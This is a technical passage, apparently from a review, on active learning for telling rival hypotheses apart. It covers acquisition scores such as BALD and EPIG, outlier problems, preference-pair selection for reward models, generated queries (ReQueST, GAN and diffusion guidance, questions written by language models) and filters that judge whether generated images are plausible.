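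More recently, in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Chew and Wang (2026) confirmed that common scores find the deciding examples. On average, 35.8% of the examples chosen for low confidence broke the misleading correlation, compared with 3.6% of random ones. They also found that labeling these examples often helped little, for reasons related to the last step of the procedure.

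### Why high scores also pick out bad inputs

A photo can score highly without helping to decide between the hypotheses. If a photo is so blurred that every hypothesis gives "cow" and "camel" a 50% chance each, a score based on low confidence will rank it first. The information-gain score from the previous section avoids this by subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if the hypothesis were known. In active learning, this score is called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) when it measures information about a model's parameters. But networks often make confident but conflicting predictions on inputs unlike their training data, so an unreadable photo can get as high a BALD score as a photo of a cow on sand.

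Suppose a pool of 100,000 photos contains 50 with mismatched backgrounds and 1,000 that nobody can read, and the score ranks both kinds above the rest without separating them. A batch of 16 photos chosen for labeling then has a 46% chance of containing no mismatched photo. If it contains only one, and people guess on the other 15, using the labels to choose between two heads gives the better one only about 60% of the time.

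A less obvious kind of bad input caused active learning to fail in visual question answering, where a system answers written questions about pictures. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna et al., 2021) tested eight selection methods with five models on four datasets and found little or no improvement over random selection. The methods tended to select what the paper calls collective outliers, groups of similar examples that the models could not learn. Some questions required outside knowledge or asked about text in the picture, which the models could not read. Others had several correct answers, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several objects.

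To find these examples, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on all the labels. For each example, they recorded the model's average confidence in the correct answer during training and how much that confidence varied. Between 25% and 30% of examples were low on both measures. Wrong labels were too rare to explain this. The researchers looked at 100 of the hard examples from two of the datasets, and all belonged to groups like those above. When they removed the worst half of the pool, active learning needed one-third to one-half as many labels as random selection. Removing a quarter or a tenth helped less.

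This diagnosis is useful, but a developer could not use it to filter the pool in advance because it requires correct labels for every example. Such a filter could also remove the wrong examples. A network that has learned the background rule will have low confidence in "cow" for a cow on sand, perhaps throughout training, so the most valuable photo in the pool can look like an outlier that the network cannot learn.

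What counts as an outlier also depends on the model and the purpose. A question about a word on a wall is useless to a network that cannot read but may be very informative for one that can. An underspecified question can reveal a gap in the instructions people gave.

A developer can check for outliers by labeling a small random batch alongside the high-scoring one. If the random labels improve the model just as much, the high-scoring inputs are probably outliers. Looking through the top 50 inputs takes even less work and often reveals the problem at once.

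### Scoring by the effect on deployment predictions

Outliers score highly partly because BALD rewards any information about the model, even if it will never affect a prediction that matters. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, propose measuring information about predictions instead. Their expected predictive information gain (EPIG) is

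EPIG(x) = average over x\* of I(y; y\* | x, x\*)

where x is the candidate query and y its unknown label. The input x\* is drawn at random from a target distribution, normally the deployment distribution, and y\* is its label. I is the mutual information between the two labels, or how much learning one would reduce uncertainty about the other.

Suppose the developer is unsure whether people want the animal rule or the background rule, and whether they would call a certain pattern of colored static "cow" or "camel". All four combinations are equally likely. A label for the static and a label for a cow on sand each provide 1 bit of information about the hypothesis, so BALD ranks them equally. But the label for the static gives no information about any deployment photo, so its EPIG is zero. The label for the cow on sand resolves 1 bit of uncertainty about every photo with a mismatched background,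 so if 5% of deployment photos are of this kind, its EPIG is 0.05 bits.

Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that the difference between the two kinds of information can be arbitrarily large. In their example, an unknown curve has similar values at nearby points and almost unrelated values at distant points. The task is to predict the curve between 0 and 1, but the queries are at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². As M grows, the information these queries provide about the whole curve goes to infinity, while the information they provide about the part between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

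The problem gets worse in larger pools, because they contain more extreme inputs for BALD to select. In a two-dimensional test with a pool of 100,000 points and a budget of 50 labels, BALD did much worse than random selection, even though the pool and the test data came from the same distribution. EPIG worked well in the same test. Adding more unlabeled data to find rare deciding inputs can therefore worsen results unless the score also accounts for relevance.

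The researchers also tested a task in which only handwritten 1s and 7s mattered, but the pool contained all ten digits and people would label the others "neither". EPIG's advantage over BALD was much larger here than on a pool containing only relevant digits. It remained strong even when the researchers assumed no knowledge of the real target distribution and so drew the target inputs from the mixed pool. EPIG also matched or beat BALD on three standard datasets of telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings.

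Bickford Smith and colleagues argue against removing irrelevant inputs before scoring, because a developer often cannot tell at the outset which inputs are relevant. An input that is rare in deployment may share an important feature with common ones, so its label can be very informative about theirs. EPIG can give such an input a high score, whereas a filter based on rarity would discard it.

Separating candidates from targets also helps when people cannot label deployment data for legal or ethical reasons, because the developer can use private records as targets and choose queries from a public pool. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) credits the score to a 1992 proposal by David MacKay, and *Causal-EPIG* (2025) adapts the score to estimating the effects of treatments.

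A weakness of EPIG for disambiguation is that its definition weights each ambiguity by how often it matters and ignores how much harm it could do. If 0.05% of deployment photos have mismatched backgrounds, a photo that would decide between the animal and background rules scores 0.0005 bits. A photo that would resolve a harmless ambiguity affecting 1% of photos scores 20 times as much. The estimate can also miss the rare case entirely if the sample of target photos contains no mismatch. Developers can include more of the situations they are worried about among the targets, since the formula works with any target distribution.

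### Removing near-duplicates and labeling

The highest-scoring inputs are often near-duplicates. If a wildlife camera takes ten frames of one cow on a beach, all ten will score highly, but labeling all ten will resolve the same ambiguity as labeling one. To avoid this, a developer can group similar inputs by the distance between their features and keep one or two from each group.

Some selection methods build this variety into the score. Core-Set selection chooses examples so that every input in the pool has a labeled example nearby. BADGE combines uncertainty with variety, using the change each example would cause in the network. In Chew and Wang's experiments, 54.4% of the examples chosen by Core-Set broke the misleading correlation, an even larger share than when examples were chosen for low confidence. But Karamcheti and colleagues found that Core-Set kept choosing outliers because they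 differed from everything else in the pool.

The distance has to reflect differences that matter. If the features mostly describe backgrounds, a cow and a camel on the same beach may count as duplicates, and removing one of them could leave a mixed rule untested. This mistake is easy to spot by looking at a few of the groups.

People then label the batch, using the separate replies described earlier for queries they cannot answer. If they report that many inputs are unreadable, this suggests that the score is selecting outliers, and the developer should fix the score before buying more labels.

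### Using the labels

Most active learning systems add the new labels to the training set and retrain. Chew and Wang show that this can waste good queries. They began with 4,500 labels and added 500 more in batches of 100. After the first batch, the new labels contributed about 2% of the training loss. If a third of the batch broke the correlation, those examples contributed less than 1%. A large network can memorize so few exceptions and keep using the wrong rule elsewhere.

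With this approach, the choice of queries made almost no difference on CivilComments, a collection of online comments. Accuracy on examples that broke the correlation was between 39% and 41% for random selection, low-confidence selection, Core-Set and BADGE. The choice mattered more on Waterbirds, where accuracy was 43.8% with random selection, 49.6% with low-confidence selection and 39.1% with BADGE.

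Their alternative keeps the new labels separate. If D₀ is the original labeled set and D₁ is the first batch of queries, the network's parameters θ minimize

L(θ; D₀) + L(θ − η∇L(θ; D₀); D₁)

The second term takes one training step of size η on the old labels and then measures the error on the new ones. Minimizing it favors parameters for which learning from the old labels also improves predictions on the new ones. Learning more about backgrounds reduces the error on ordinary photos but increases it on mismatched ones, so the second term discourages it. Learning about the animal reduces the error on both kinds of photo. After each later batch, the training step also uses the earlier batches.

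With this method, accuracy on the correlation-breaking examples rose to 69.0% for BADGE on Waterbirds and 63.1% for Core-Set on CivilComments. Accuracy with random queries also rose, but only to 57.8% and 49.2%. Careful selection therefore helped more once the network made better use of the labels. The advantage grew with the share of queries that broke the correlation. The method requires more computation, since after n batches each training step takes n + 1 passes through the network in each direction.

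DivDis avoids the dilution problem differently, using the labels only to choose among finished heads. This works with very few labels but cannot improve a poor head. Retraining can, but it needs more labels. With either approach, it is worth holding some labeled queries out of training. If the network gets the queries it trained on right but fails on the held-out ones, it has memorized the answers without changing its rule.

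### Choosing pairs of language-model responses

When the hypotheses are reward functions for a language model, the pool usually consists of model-written responses to real prompts. For the pool to be in-distribution, the prompts should resemble what users ask, and the responses should resemble what the model in training will write. The model's writing changes as it learns to earn a higher reward, so responses collected at the start of training may no longer be typical by the end. Online methods address this by collecting comparisons between responses from the current model.

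*Random Is Hard to Beat* suggests that active selection may add little when the current model already supplies a rich set of relevant responses. The paper tested a two-stage method that selects prompts on which the language model is uncertain, then filters response pairs by the difference in their predicted rewards.

Melikidze and colleagues used a broader pool. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models from 12 families each wrote a response. A group of small networks estimated the reward of each response and the uncertainty of that estimate, and a selection method then chose one pair. Another language model judged which response was better, so the results do not show how reliably people would have answered. The researchers used the chosen pairs both to fine-tune a language model and to train a separate reward model:

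| Pairs chosen | Gain in fine-tuned model | Gain in reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 points | 27.8 points |
| Most uncertain comparison | 1.6 points | 29.7 points |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 12.0 points | 33.9 points |
| Same small and large model every time | 13.7 points | 10.0 points |

Selecting pairs for uncertainty was worse than random selection for fine-tuning and about as good for the reward model, where the researchers treat differences below 2 points as noise. Selecting pairs with a large plausible difference worked well for both. Choosing 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons this way produced a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 random ones. The reward model improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 comparisons to match one trained on the full original dataset.

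The method in the last row of the table shows the danger of a narrow pool. It always pairs a small model's response with one from a large model in the same family, and assumes that the large model's response is better. The resulting reward model was poor, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety. This may be because a reward function can fit all of these pairs by recognizing the large model's style, just as a classifier can fit the cow photos by recognizing grass.

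*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* argues for the opposite kind of pair, those in which the two responses seem almost equally good. Its practical score is

D − |m|

where m is the estimated difference in reward and D is the uncertainty of that estimate. A positive score means that either response could still be the better one. The paper gives an example with d separate comparisons, all of them clear except for one with a small reward difference ε. A method that reduces uncertainty everywhere needs about d/ε² labels, and the new score needs about d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 labels against 200. On a public dataset of human comparisons, the score also predicted people's choices more accurately than five other methods.

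The two recommendations conflict less than they seem, because the papers have different goals. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* aims to predict the winner of every pair, however close, and leaves open how this affects the final language model. Melikidze and colleagues want comparisons that teach a model to write better responses, and a pair with an obvious difference in quality gives the model a clear example.

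Disambiguation requires a pair for which the surviving reward functions predict opposite winners. Suppose that for one pair, some of them score response A 3 units above response B and others score B 3 units above A, so m is 0 and D is 3. For another pair, m is 4 and D is 1, so they all predict the same winner. The score D − |m| is 3 for the first pair and −3 for the second. The largest plausible difference, roughly |m| + D, is 3 for the first and 5 for the second, so the method that maximizes it would choose the second pair, even though the reward functions already agree on the winner. That method may be better for collecting training data, but D − |m| is better suited to deciding between rival reward functions.

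The score D − |m| can also be positive for a pair that is a close call. If the difference is 0 with an uncertainty of 0.2, the score is 0.2, and the person's answer will be close to random. A developer who wants reliable answers should look for pairs with a large D as well as a small |m|.

All of these scores compare only pairs of responses to the available prompts. Melikidze and colleagues choose one pair for every prompt and leave the selection of prompts to future work. If two reward functions differ only on requests that involve a conflict like the trolley problem, and no available prompt involves one, generating more responses to the existing prompts is unlikely to reveal the difference.

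## Generating queries with a model of the data

When no real input in the pool separates the hypotheses, a developer can generate one. A generative model trained on real data can produce pictures or behaviors that nobody has recorded, while mostly avoiding the meaningless noise that an unrestricted search would find. The developer searches the model's outputs for one with a high acquisition score and shows it to a person.

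### Searching a latent space

Many image generators build each image from a short list of numbers called a latent code. A color image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, but its code may contain only 32. A network G turns the code z into an image G(z), and similar codes usually produce similar images. An algorithm can therefore improve a query in small steps:

1. Choose a starting code, either at random or by encoding a real image.
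2. Generate the image and compute its acquisition score J.
3. Calculate how a small change to each number in the code would affect J, and move the code in the direction that raises it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the score stops improving.

The search often stops at a code that is only better than its close neighbors, so developers usually run it from several starting points.

Searching codes instead of pixels is already a restriction, because most arrangements of pixels have no code. But a code unlike that of any real image can still produce a distorted picture. To discourage this, the algorithm can maximize the sum introduced earlier,

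J(x) + λ log p(x)

where x = G(z) and λ is the weight on realism. Suppose query A is a garbled hybrid with J = 0.9 and log p = −60, and query B is a clear picture with J = 0.5 and log p = −40.

| λ | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | A |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.1 | A |
| 0.02 | −0.3 | −0.3 | Tie |
| 0.05 | −2.1 | −1.5 | B |

A scores 0.4 higher than B on usefulness but 20 lower on log-probability, so B scores higher overall when 20λ > 0.4, or λ > 0.02.

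A value of λ that works well in one project may be useless in another, because the scale of log p depends on the model and the scale of J depends on the acquisition score. Reddy and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 with one acquisition score and 0.01 with another on the same set of images. To choose λ, developers can generate queries at several values and measure how often two people agree on the labels.

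Raising λ does not always make queries more natural. At very high values, the search amounts to finding the model's most probable output, which may be bland or cartoonish. If the latent codes follow a Gaussian distribution and p measures the probability of the code, log p falls with the squared distance from the zero code, so a large λ pulls every query toward the same average image.

### Early experiments with images

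Zhu and Bento (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Active Learning*, used a generative adversarial network, or GAN. This consists of a generator that produces images and a second network that tries to tell them from real ones, and training each against the other improves both. Zhu and Bento then searched for codes that minimize

|w · φ(G(z)) + b|

where φ(x) is a list of features of the image, and w and b define the classifier's boundary. The expression is zero on the boundary, where the classifier is least certain. There was no λ term, so only the generator kept the queries natural.

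They returned to the task of telling 5s from 7s, on which Lang and Baum had failed in 1992, and produced much clearer images. The classifier started with 50 labeled digits and received ten new labels at a time. When they tested it on digits from a different source, 350 labels gave higher accuracy than the 70.4% reached by training on all 11,000 labeled images in the original collection. But on test digits from the same source as the training data, accuracy began to fall after about 100 labels.

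Zhu and Bento suspect that the search kept returning nearly identical images from one part of the boundary. A pool contains a limited number of images near the boundary, so an algorithm that selects from it eventually has to choose images from other areas, whereas a generator can keep producing similar ones indefinitely. Labeling a batch of random real images after every five generated batches improved the results on digits from the other source.

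Color pictures were harder, and people could not confidently identify most of the generated cats and dogs. The researchers switched to cars and horses and told labelers to skip any picture they could not recognize. In *A comprehensive survey on deep active learning in medical image analysis*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2023) still warned that people may be unable to identify generated images, but they considered newer generators promising for medical scans.

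Huijser and van Gemert (2017), in *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, asked people to mark where a row of generated images changes from one class to another. Their algorithm generates the row along a line through the latent space, at right angles to the classifier's current boundary. If the row runs from a clear 0 to a clear 8, for example, the person marks where the 0 turns into an 8. The algorithm then fits the classifier's boundary to these marks as well as to ordinary labels.

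A single mark showing where the label changes in a row of images can replace several separate labels. In a row of 16 images, the change can fall in any of 15 gaps or not occur at all, and distinguishing these 16 possibilities would take four yes-or-no answers. Baum and Lang used binary search to find the same crossing point, but they showed people one blend at a time, while someone who sees the whole row can compare neighboring images.

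Ten people each marked ten rows from each of three datasets:

| Images | Rows with no visible change | Average deviation from the mean mark |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0s and 8s | 2 | 4 images |
| House numbers, 0s and 8s | 1 | 1 image |
| Shoes and handbags | 5 | 9 images |

People saw no change in eight of the 30 rows, mostly because the generator had not learned to draw shoes and handbags well. Huijser and van Gemert also simulated marks with random errors, and the advantage over ordinary labels disappeared when the errors reached a standard deviation of about four images for the digits and five for the shoes and handbags. People were therefore accurate enough on house numbers, borderline on handwritten digits and too inconsistent on shoes and handbags. In a test with ten real marks per dataset, the improvement was statistically significant only for handwritten digits.

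### ReQueST

Reddy and colleagues' method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), generates behaviors instead of single images, so it needs a model of how situations begin and a dynamics model, which predicts what follows each action. The reward model consists of four networks that classify each step of a behavior as good, unsafe or neutral, and each category has a fixed reward.

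In each round, the algorithm generates one query for each of four acquisition scores:

- **Uncertainty** is high when the four networks disagree. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each network's prediction and the mean prediction, which equals the information-gain score described earlier, with the four networks as the candidate hypotheses.
- **High predicted reward** finds behavior that the reward model considers excellent, so that the user can correct it if the model is wrong.
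- **Low predicted reward** finds behavior that the model considers unsafe, which is often rare in ordinary data.
- **Novelty** is high for behavior that differs from everything the user has already labeled.

The user labels each step, the networks retrain, and the process continues until the user is satisfied.

Only the uncertainty score depends on disagreement among the four networks, so the high-reward score can reveal a mistake they all share. In the navigation task, the first examples showed an agent moving up and to the right until it reached its goal. The networks extrapolated higher rewards for going even farther in that direction. The high-reward queries therefore showed the agent in the far corner, and the simulated user labeled them neutral. These labels corrected the mistake before any agent could act on it.

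Reddy and colleagues tested the method in three domains and varied how realistic the queries had to be:

| Domain | Query | Change between training and test | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | A handwritten digit | 5 to 9 in training, 0 to 4 in the test | Intermediate λ |
| Navigation | One move across a square | Start in the opposite corner | λ = 0 |
| Car Racing | A 50-step drive | None | Strictest |

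In the strictest setting (λ = ∞), the algorithm chooses only a starting situation and a series of actions, and the dynamics model predicts the situations that follow. In the other settings, the algorithm also chooses the later situations, so it can place one after another even when no action would lead from the first to the second.

The navigation result follows from the design of the task. Each query showed a single move from the starting corner, and the agent could travel at most 0.01 units per step in a square one unit wide. A strictly realistic query could therefore never show the agent near the trap on the far side. With λ = 0, the query could place the agent anywhere. Such a jump is physically impossible, but a person could still easily see that it ended in the trap. In this case, requiring realistic queries excluded useful ones without making the labels more reliable.

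In Car Racing, the optimization at first produced incomprehensible drives even at high values of λ, which suggests that increasing λ may not be enough to make a query comprehensible. The researchers had to start each query from a real frame and restrict the search to futures that were possible under the dynamics model. The strictest setting then worked best, probably because the test used the same kind of driving as training.

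On MNIST, the simulated user was a program that labeled each image by comparing it with labeled digits. It could return a digit for any image, so illegible queries carried no penalty. If people had done the labeling, the best λ would probably have been higher.

ReQueST also needed fewer labels than querying random samples from the same generative model, and the difference was largest in Car Racing. Removing the low-reward score hurt most there, because cars rarely left the road in the ordinary data. On MNIST, the novelty score helped early, but later it selected images that had unusual codes and showed the same few digits, so labeling them was wasteful. Generating queries was useful because the test conditions differed from the training conditions. When the researchers tested the MNIST and navigation models under their training conditions, ReQueST did no better than querying real examples,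 and sometimes did worse.

### Human raters and blurry video

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with human contractors. The agent had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge of a virtual arena. Twenty contractors explored the arena for a total of 160 hours, and the researchers trained a dynamics model on the recordings. A contractor then watched short videos generated by this model and drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment.

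The first 500 videos showed random actions. The researchers generated another 200 by searching for actions that led to the highest predicted reward (100 videos) or the lowest (100 videos). They used no λ, because the search changed only the actions and the dynamics model produced every frame. This is similar to the strictest setting of the original method. Drawing all the curves took ten hours.

The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random. Training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard agent. The standard agent learned to eat all three apples but fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All the falls during ReQueST's training were accidents by contractors while they explored. The experiment shows that the method can work with real people, but it did not test whether the optimized videos were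 more useful than the same number of random ones.

The generated video was often poor. Apples flickered in and out of view as the agent moved, and longer scenes sometimes turned into a jumble of colors. Rahtz and colleagues report that this reduced the quality of the feedback and the agent's performance. Contractors already found it hard to judge distances consistently, and blurry images made it harder. More training data helped only up to a point, so the researchers suspect the main limit was the design of the dynamics model.

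The instructions made this problem worse. Contractors were to draw −10 if the agent was close to the edge, up to 10 as it approached an apple, and 0 if no apple was in view or the video was too blurry to understand. The reward model therefore could not distinguish a contractor's uncertainty from a judgment that nothing was happening. If the agent was near the edge in a blurry scene, the model would learn that the agent's position was neutral. A separate reply for unreadable frames would have let the researchers leave those frames out of training.

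Only about ten of the first 500 random videos also showed the most important event, the agent eating an apple. When contractors labeled moments as good, unsafe or neutral instead of drawing curves, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. The curves worked better because they also gave credit for approaching an apple, which happened much more often than eating one.

### Guided image generation

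Diffusion models produce much sharper images than the GANs of 2017. They start with noise and remove a little of it at each step. Kniesel, Hermosilla and Ropinski (2025), in *Active Learning Inspired ControlNet Guidance for Augmenting Semantic Segmentation Datasets*, steer this process toward informative images. At each step, their method estimates what the finished image will look like, calculates how to raise its acquisition score, and adjusts the unfinished image:

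xₜ → xₜ + η ∇J(x̂₀)

Here xₜ is the unfinished image, x̂₀ is the estimate of the finished one, and ∇J is the direction of change that raises the score fastest. The constant η sets the strength of the guidance, so raising it has a similar effect to lowering λ. The guidance has almost no effect if η is too low, and the image may no longer resemble the original data if η is too high. The method works with an existing generator without retraining it.

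Kniesel and colleagues used it to train networks that identify the object at every pixel of a photo. They redrew an object in each photo but kept its outline, so that the existing labels would still apply. On a dataset with 171 categories, a standard measure of overlap between predicted and correct regions rose from 43.6% without generated images to 44.1% with unguided ones and 45.4% with guided ones. On an easier dataset, the figures were 91.4%, 91.7% and 91.9%.

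A smaller test compared three scores for guiding image generation. Guiding images toward high uncertainty gave 40.2%. Guiding them toward disagreement gave 40.0%, partly because the method simulates several networks by randomly switching off parts of one, which made the direction of improvement noisy. Guiding them toward a high error on the existing label gave 39.8%. This sometimes turned the object into something else, so the error was high because the label no longer matched the image.

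A person labeling the image would notice such a change, but nobody labeled these images. The experiment shows that guidance can find useful training images, but it did not test whether people can answer the resulting queries. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) also generate data without asking anyone, to train reward models for language models. They represent two responses as lists of numbers, add a little random noise to each, and assume that people's preference between them stays the same. They prove that this is approximately true if the noise is small and the generator is accurate. The new pairs can make training more efficient, but they only repeat judgments people have already made. They also have no readable text, so a developer could not show them to a person.

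### Questions written by language models

For text, a developer can ask a language model to write the query. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who enjoys articles about tennis. The user may follow professional tournaments or want to improve their own serve. A few liked articles could fit both explanations, but asking about an invented article on serving technique would help to distinguish them.

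In their experiments, GPT-4 saw a description of the task and the conversation so far, then wrote the next question. It used one of three formats:

- An example to judge, such as whether a form should accept the address "user@subdomain.example.com".
- A yes-or-no question, such as whether to allow special characters in addresses.
- An open question, such as what the person thinks about numbers and capital letters in addresses.

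People could answer in any format and at any length. After five minutes, GPT-4 used the conversation to predict how the person would judge a set of new cases. Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three tasks: recommending articles, checking email addresses, or deciding when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

In most comparisons, questions from GPT-4 led to better predictions than a paragraph written by the participant. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph in all three tasks, although the difference was not statistically significant for the bread task. In the article task, the researchers also had participants label real articles from a collection of 160,000. GPT-4's questions, especially the open ones, worked significantly better than this labeling. Participants found answering the questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding.

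This result favors generated queries, but it doesn't directly test disambiguation. Li and colleagues chose real articles for variety rather than for disagreement between hypotheses. They found little difference between selection methods in simulations, but a method that targeted particular rival hypotheses might have done better. Each combination of task and method had only 20 to 30 participants. On the other hand, language models have improved greatly since 2023, and Li and colleagues expected more capable models to ask better questions.

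The prompt asks for an edge case that is informative and easy to answer, and the language model has to balance the two without an explicit λ or acquisition score. Li and colleagues suggest adding an explicit measure of uncertainty or disagreement. For example, GPT-4 could write 50 possible email addresses, and the developer could show people the ones that the surviving hypotheses classify differently.

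A general question can resolve many cases at once. If someone says plus signs are not allowed, that answer covers every address with a plus sign, while a judgment about one address may have several explanations. This is close to Angluin's suggestion of asking questions in a higher-level description language. But people's general statements can be wrong. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Following a general answer with a few concrete examples, including some the stated rule would reject, is therefore safer.

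Li and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4, which played people with invented biographies. It imitated real answers well for articles and email addresses but not for the bread task. Simulated users may therefore be least reliable for moral questions, where a mistaken hypothesis could do the most harm.

### Generators that repeat the training correlation

A generator can fail for the same reason as the classifier it produces queries for. If every cow in its training data stands on grass and every camel on sand, the data contain no evidence that the animal and the background can vary separately, so the generator may never produce a cow on sand.

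A generator trained on such photos needs only one number in its latent code to represent both features, low for cows on grass and high for camels on sand. Changing that number changes the animal and the background together, and a halfway value produces a blend of both animals on a blend of both backgrounds. Even if a person could say where the cow becomes a camel, the background would change at about the same point, so the answer would fit both rules.

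The realism term adds to the problem. Suppose a generator was trained on a broader collection with one cow on sand for every 2,000 cows on grass. If the two kinds of picture are equally varied, log p is lower for a cow on sand by the natural logarithm of 2,000, or about 7.6. At λ = 0.02, this reduces the total by 0.15, which is small compared with the 1 bit that a correct label could provide. But if the training data contained no cows on sand, log p might be 200 lower. The penalty would then be 4, while a yes-or-no answer can provide at most 1 bit. The same λ can therefore allow rare inputs but exclude those missing from the generator's training data.

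The MNIST experiment avoided this problem. The classifier's training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, but Reddy and colleagues trained the generator on all ten digits. They note that this let ReQueST produce the digits 0 to 4, which made up the entire test. The success on MNIST therefore depended on training the generator on broader data than the classifier's, and does not show that a generator can produce a kind of input missing from its own training data.

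A generator does not always have to produce the dangerous event itself. Rahtz and colleagues repeated their experiment after removing every recording in which a contractor had fallen off the edge or touched a forbidden object. The agent trained on the remaining recordings was about as safe as the original. Those recordings still showed the agent approaching the edge, and contractors had marked these moments as dangerous. But the researchers point out that some tasks give no such warning. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor does not look unsafe until it lets go.

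The cow example may also have intermediate cases, such as a cow on dry grass with patches of sand, which would provide some evidence against the background rule. Some generators may also learn to combine features that never appeared together in their training data, especially if the data include animals on plain backgrounds and beaches without animals. A developer should check whether a generator can do this, because it can produce excellent images of everything in its training data and still be unable to produce the image that is needed.

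The most direct remedy is to train the generator on broader data. Photos from many sources probably include cows on beaches, and a generator trained on them may be able to produce such an image if it accepts written descriptions. But if those photos are available for labeling, selecting a real one is simpler and avoids the generator's mistakes. Generation is more useful when the broader data are private, when the situation needed to resolve the ambiguity would be dangerous to create, or when the generator can combine features from its training data in a new way.

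Language models have unusually broad training data, so they can easily describe a cow on a beach or a trolley with people on both tracks. But their questions can still miss cases. For example, a set of 50 questions about email addresses may include none about addresses in non-Latin alphabets, and the person answering may not think of them either.

Before relying on a generator, a developer can look through its random outputs for a known mismatch, such as a cow on sand. If mismatches are rare, this takes thousands of samples, as it would with a pool of real data. If none appears and the developer has a real photo of a cow on sand, they can start a search from that photo and check whether the generator can reproduce it. If the result shows the cow on grass instead, that would show that the generator has learned the same correlation as the classifier.

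## Filtering generated queries or replacing them with real inputs

A generator that can produce a cow on sand will also produce images that nobody can label. The realism weight λ makes such images less common but does not eliminate them. A developer can use a plausibility filter to discard generated images that seem unrealistic or unrecognizable. Alternatively, the developer can use each generated image to find a similar real photo and ask people about that photo instead.

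### Reconstruction-error filters

Many image filters use a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder network compresses an image into a short code and a decoder network rebuilds the image from that code. Because a VAE learns to rebuild the images in its training data, it usually rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately. The filter rejects an image if the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the image and its rebuilt version, exceeds a threshold.

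Riccio and Tonella compare two ways to set the threshold. DAIV (distribution-aware input validation) requires a set of known anomalies, such as pictures of clothing for a filter that should accept handwritten digits. It tries many thresholds on a mixture of digits and clothing and keeps the one with the highest F-measure:

F = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of digits that pass, FP is the number of clothing pictures that pass, and FN is the number of digits the filter rejects. F equals 1 if every digit passes and no clothing does.

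SelfOracle needs no anomalies to set its threshold. It fits a smooth curve to the reconstruction errors of the training images and places the threshold so that a chosen share of the area under the curve lies above it. If the developer accepts a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the error that about 1% of training images would exceed.

DAIV and SelfOracle are both weakest on the images that matter in disambiguation. Digits and clothing look so different that many thresholds may separate them, and the one DAIV picks may not separate a clear 5 from a blend of a 5 and a 7. SelfOracle's false-alarm rate applies only to images like those in the training set, and good disambiguation queries often differ from them.

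### Agreement with people

Riccio and Tonella tested both filters on the output of five programs that alter or generate images until a classifier mislabels them. Two of the programs change pixels, two search a generative model, and one edits the outline of a digit. The images were handwritten digits, house numbers and, for four of the programs, photos based on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. Two of 220 assessors judged each image and could answer that it showed nothing from the task. The filters accepted 84% of the images on average, and their results matched the assessors' judgments 78% of the time.

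An agreement rate of 78% is less impressive than it sounds, because people accepted most of the images too. The two assessors agreed with each other on 914 images and considered 819 of them valid. A filter that passed everything would therefore have agreed with people about 90% of the time. Adding up the results for all programs and tasks gives a clearer picture:

| Filter | Valid images passed | Invalid images rejected |
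|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 603 of 819 (74%) | 40 of 95 (42%) |
| SelfOracle | 712 of 819 (87%) | 29 of 95 (31%) |

The filters caught invalid images only among the house numbers. People judged 25 of the handwritten digits and ImageNet photos invalid, and both filters passed all 25.

The filters would be more useful if a larger share of the candidates were invalid, but at these rates, even if half were invalid, either filter would raise the share of valid ones only from 50% to about 56%. Obvious noise might be easier to catch than the images in this study. The table also leaves out the 15% of images on which the two assessors disagreed, which may be the borderline cases where a developer most wants a filter.

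The filters wrongly rejected many digits whose backgrounds differed from those in the training set. Every training digit has a black background, so the filters were trained on no digits with gray ones. DeepXplore, one of the programs that change pixels, can brighten a whole image or add patches to it. People recognized 75 of DeepXplore's digits, but DAIV passed only 10 of those and SelfOracle only 15. Riccio and Tonella had set SelfOracle's threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, while its actual rate on these digits was 80%.

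A filter trained only on photos of cows on grass and camels on sand may reject a cow on sand, just as digits on gray were rejected. Riccio and Tonella trained the filters on the same images as the classifier, which is reasonable for checking whether an image resembles the classifier's training images. A disambiguation filter should be trained on a broader collection, for the same reason that the generator should.

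Broader data can cause the opposite problem, where the filters accept meaningless images. ImageNet is so varied that the VAEs learned to rebuild almost any image from small-scale features such as textures and edges, including incoherent mixtures of objects. One program produced ten ImageNet-style images on which the assessors agreed. Both filters passed all ten, although people considered four of them meaningless.

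The study also checked whether valid images kept the label of the image they came from. On house numbers, only 38% did on average, and only 9% did for one program that searches a generative model. That program's images looked like real house numbers but usually showed a different digit from the original. This is harmless for a disambiguation query, because a person provides a new label, but if the developer reuses the old label instead, it will often be wrong.

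### Results with newer generators

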